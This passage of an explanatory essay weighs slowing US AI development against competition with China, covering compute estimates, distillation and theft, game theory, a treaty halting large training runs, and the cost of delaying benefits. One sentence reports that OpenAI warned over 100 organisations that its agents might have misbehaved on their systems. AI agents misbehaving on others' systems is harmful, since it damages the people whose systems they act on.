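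Other estimates of the compute gap are smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 12%, or about six to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million American AI chips against 4.6 million Chinese ones by the end of 2025. That is about three to one, though the gap in computing power is larger.

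Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Speed increases less than compute because researchers can't split all their work into parallel experiments. An American company could therefore cut its research compute by more than two-thirds and still keep up with its Chinese counterpart.

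This helps show whether the United States could keep its lead under the compute caps that others have proposed. Suppose both companies use 66% of their compute for capability research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and the American one accepts a cap of 15% on that share. It would have about 80% as much compute for capability research as the Chinese company. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, which roughly matches Parrack's figures, the American company would progress 89% as fast and gradually lose its lead.

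The table shows how long a six-month lead would last. It includes two of the objections Parrack considers: that China might pool its compute in one project, and that American export controls on chips might fail. The pooling case assumes that four American companies each have a quarter of American compute.

| Situation | American pace compared with Chinese pace | Time until a six-month lead is gone |
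|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 89% | 4.6 years |
| China pools all its compute | 72% | 1.8 years |
| China doubles its compute relative to America's | 63% | 1.4 years |

Parrack's last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. An American company that found itself three months behind could lift its cap and, moving at 1.9 times the Chinese pace, catch up in about three and a half months. That would be reassuring if capabilities were rising steadily, but much less so if the Chinese company had just automated its research.

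Parrack adds that the United States could use its spare chips to run more AI systems, including for defence. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. Going more slowly might also lose less time than it seems to. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. A steadier pace would plausibly have prevented some of this, but nobody has shown it.

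On these figures, the compute advantage is large enough to offset a cap like Dean and Larsen's for a year or more, but not to offset very slow scaling. A developer could slow to about half its present speed and still match the Chinese pace, but one that needed to slow to a tenth would fall behind.

If American companies do research almost twice as fast as Chinese companies, their lead should be growing by several months a year, yet it is still short. Either compute matters less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese companies get much of their progress from American ones.

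### When rivals copy the leader

Chinese developers can learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They can also steal algorithms or a model's weights. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the models they could distill and the work they could steal would be less advanced.

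In the earlier example, the leader loses its four-month lead after eight months at half speed. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, and that half slows down when the leader does, the lead lasts 16 months. If two-thirds comes from copying, the lead lasts 24 months, which is long enough for the leader to reach the dangerous level first. Nobody knows what share of Chinese companies' progress comes from copying.

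Blocking the copying would help the leader more. If half of the rival's progress came from copying and the leader stopped it completely, the rival would also go at half speed, and the lead would not shrink. Anthropic wants the government to disrupt distillation and tighten export controls for similar reasons. It expects safety talks with China to be most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its compute advantage.

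A developer or country can lose its lead to theft in a day. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it at will, and argues that slowing down would give companies time to improve their security. Companies are not on track to withstand a state's spies without help. If theft is already easy, going slowly also sacrifices less than it seems to, since there is little lead to lose. But a company that delays training while continuing its research gives thieves more to take, so it should improve its security first.

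### Slowing within the lead

Amodei's position follows from the competitive objection. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that he would have companies in democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, he fears, the Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, or become able to dominate democracies militarily. He also wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

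The lead may be too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If so, the lead would provide at most half the minimum he hopes for. A partial slowdown could last longer, as the compute figures suggest, but each month of it would gain less.

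Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei hasn't shown why a small Chinese lead would be so dangerous. A country could have the best model and still be behind in manufacturing, energy or military use of AI. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that advanced AI might escape human control while assuming that China's systems would obey its government. And if Chinese leaders expected the United States to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might attack before it did.

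### Seeking an agreement

The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two would not be enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

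This plan depends on China preferring a slowdown by both countries to a race. Carlsmith argues that AI development may be like a "stag hunt", in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. People often compare it instead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

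Suppose a country values a future that it leads at 100, a shared one at 70, one that its rival leads at 40, and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has an equal chance of being first. The table shows the country's expected value.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

The country should copy whatever its rival does. It would race a cautious rival only if it valued a shared future at less than about 56. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies has a similar range in which either racing or restraint can last. Each government's choice therefore depends heavily on what it expects of the other, and a government that assumes its rival will race can help cause a race.

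Carlsmith warns that real governments may not fit this picture, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush even if its rival would stop. In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls to slow down as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

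Lifland's plan also has a timing problem. If the United States stopped all research with a six-month lead, its diplomats would have about six months to reach an agreement before a Chinese company caught up. After that, the fallback of going as slowly as possible without losing would allow little slowdown. A partial pause would leave more time for talks but would be a weaker signal.

### Halting under a treaty

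Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, want governments to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. They estimate that even if the United States and China halted together, someone else would catch up in only a couple of years unless the halt applied to every country.

Under their proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

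- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations.
- Training with more than 10^22 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more chips than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce.

People could keep using existing AI. The limit on training computation is strict because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous model. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had already taken about four times the limit. Intelligence agencies and inspectors would look for hidden chips, and each of the two leading countries could check the other independently.

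Scher and colleagues believe the arrangement would have been technically sufficient when they proposed it, though advances in AI could weaken it, and they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet. They also list its drawbacks: people would lose some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the arrangement could help authoritarian governments in some ways. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

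#### How long restraint could last

Carlsmith is more hopeful about slowing AI than many sceptics, but he doubts that a halt could last for decades. He is most optimistic about regulation within one country. There, a neutral agency can approve each step without building AI itself, as an aviation regulator approves aircraft. Between countries, chips are the best means of control, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide.

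Algorithms are much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a halt, since researchers would have less compute for experiments, but AI could also speed it up. Inspectors thorough enough to rule out secret research would need frightening surveillance powers. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous AI for a few years, and that those would be the most valuable years for safety research.

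An agreement that lets development continue in approved steps, as slow scaling requires, is harder to design than a halt. To show that its next model was safe, a company might have to give an international body its most valuable algorithms. If some of that body's inspectors came from a rival country, the company would expect them to pass on what they learned, which would help any secret project there. A halt avoids this problem but leaves no way to continue when a system is safe enough.

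Carlsmith also warns that restraint can do harm:

- Governments might merge AI development into one project, or let one country enforce the rules by military force, which would concentrate power dangerously.
- Democracies might lose ground to authoritarian countries that comply less. Carlsmith thinks advocates of safety have been too reluctant to admit this.
- A badly designed slowdown could provoke a political backlash without making AI safer.
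- It could also build up an overhang.

He still thinks a wide range of attempts at restraint deserve serious effort, including some of the most ambitious. But he would give up a given form of restraint if its downsides came to outweigh the danger it prevented, even if some risk from misaligned AI remained.

### Pressing ahead

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposes any deliberate slowdown, mainly because of competition. Another argument against slowing down is that people would wait longer for the benefits of AI, which would apply even if every country slowed down together.

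Going slowly would delay benefits that could be very large. Amodei, who wants to go more slowly, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that they should generally accept a delay of at most a few years, even if the initial danger is very high, because the case for waiting depends on how fast the danger falls.

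Suppose safe superintelligence would remove some other yearly risk d, such as the risk of dying from disease, and that superintelligence has a chance p of causing a catastrophe. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than d × (1 − p). Carlsmith puts the average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%, while Bostrom uses 2.5%. For human civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. The table gives the best length of delay if p starts at 20%.

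| Yearly risk that superintelligence would remove | AI risk halves every 8 months | AI risk halves every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (other existential catastrophes) | 5 years | 20 years |
| 0.75% (death, Carlsmith's figure) | 3 years | 9 years |
| 2.5% (death, Bostrom's figure) | 2 years | 3 years |

Every entry favours some delay. But at Bostrom's figure, people alive today would do best not to wait at all if halving the danger took more than about seven years. The argument about lost benefits is therefore much stronger against a slowdown in which safety research achieves little than against a few years in which it does well. The calculation also overstates the harm of waiting, because it assumes that superintelligence would remove the other risk completely and that weaker AI would do nothing to reduce it in the meantime. Counting the interests of future generations, as Carlsmith does,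 supports a longer delay.

Opponents can also object that a pause may be hard to reverse. An agency enforcing a halt might resist ending it, and if the treaty allowed further development only after something close to proof of safety, the halt might never end. Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that such a high standard ignores the downsides of delay. But he expects real restraint to have too many gaps to become permanent. Governments could also make a slowdown expire unless they renewed it, whereas they could not undo the loss of control over a superintelligence.
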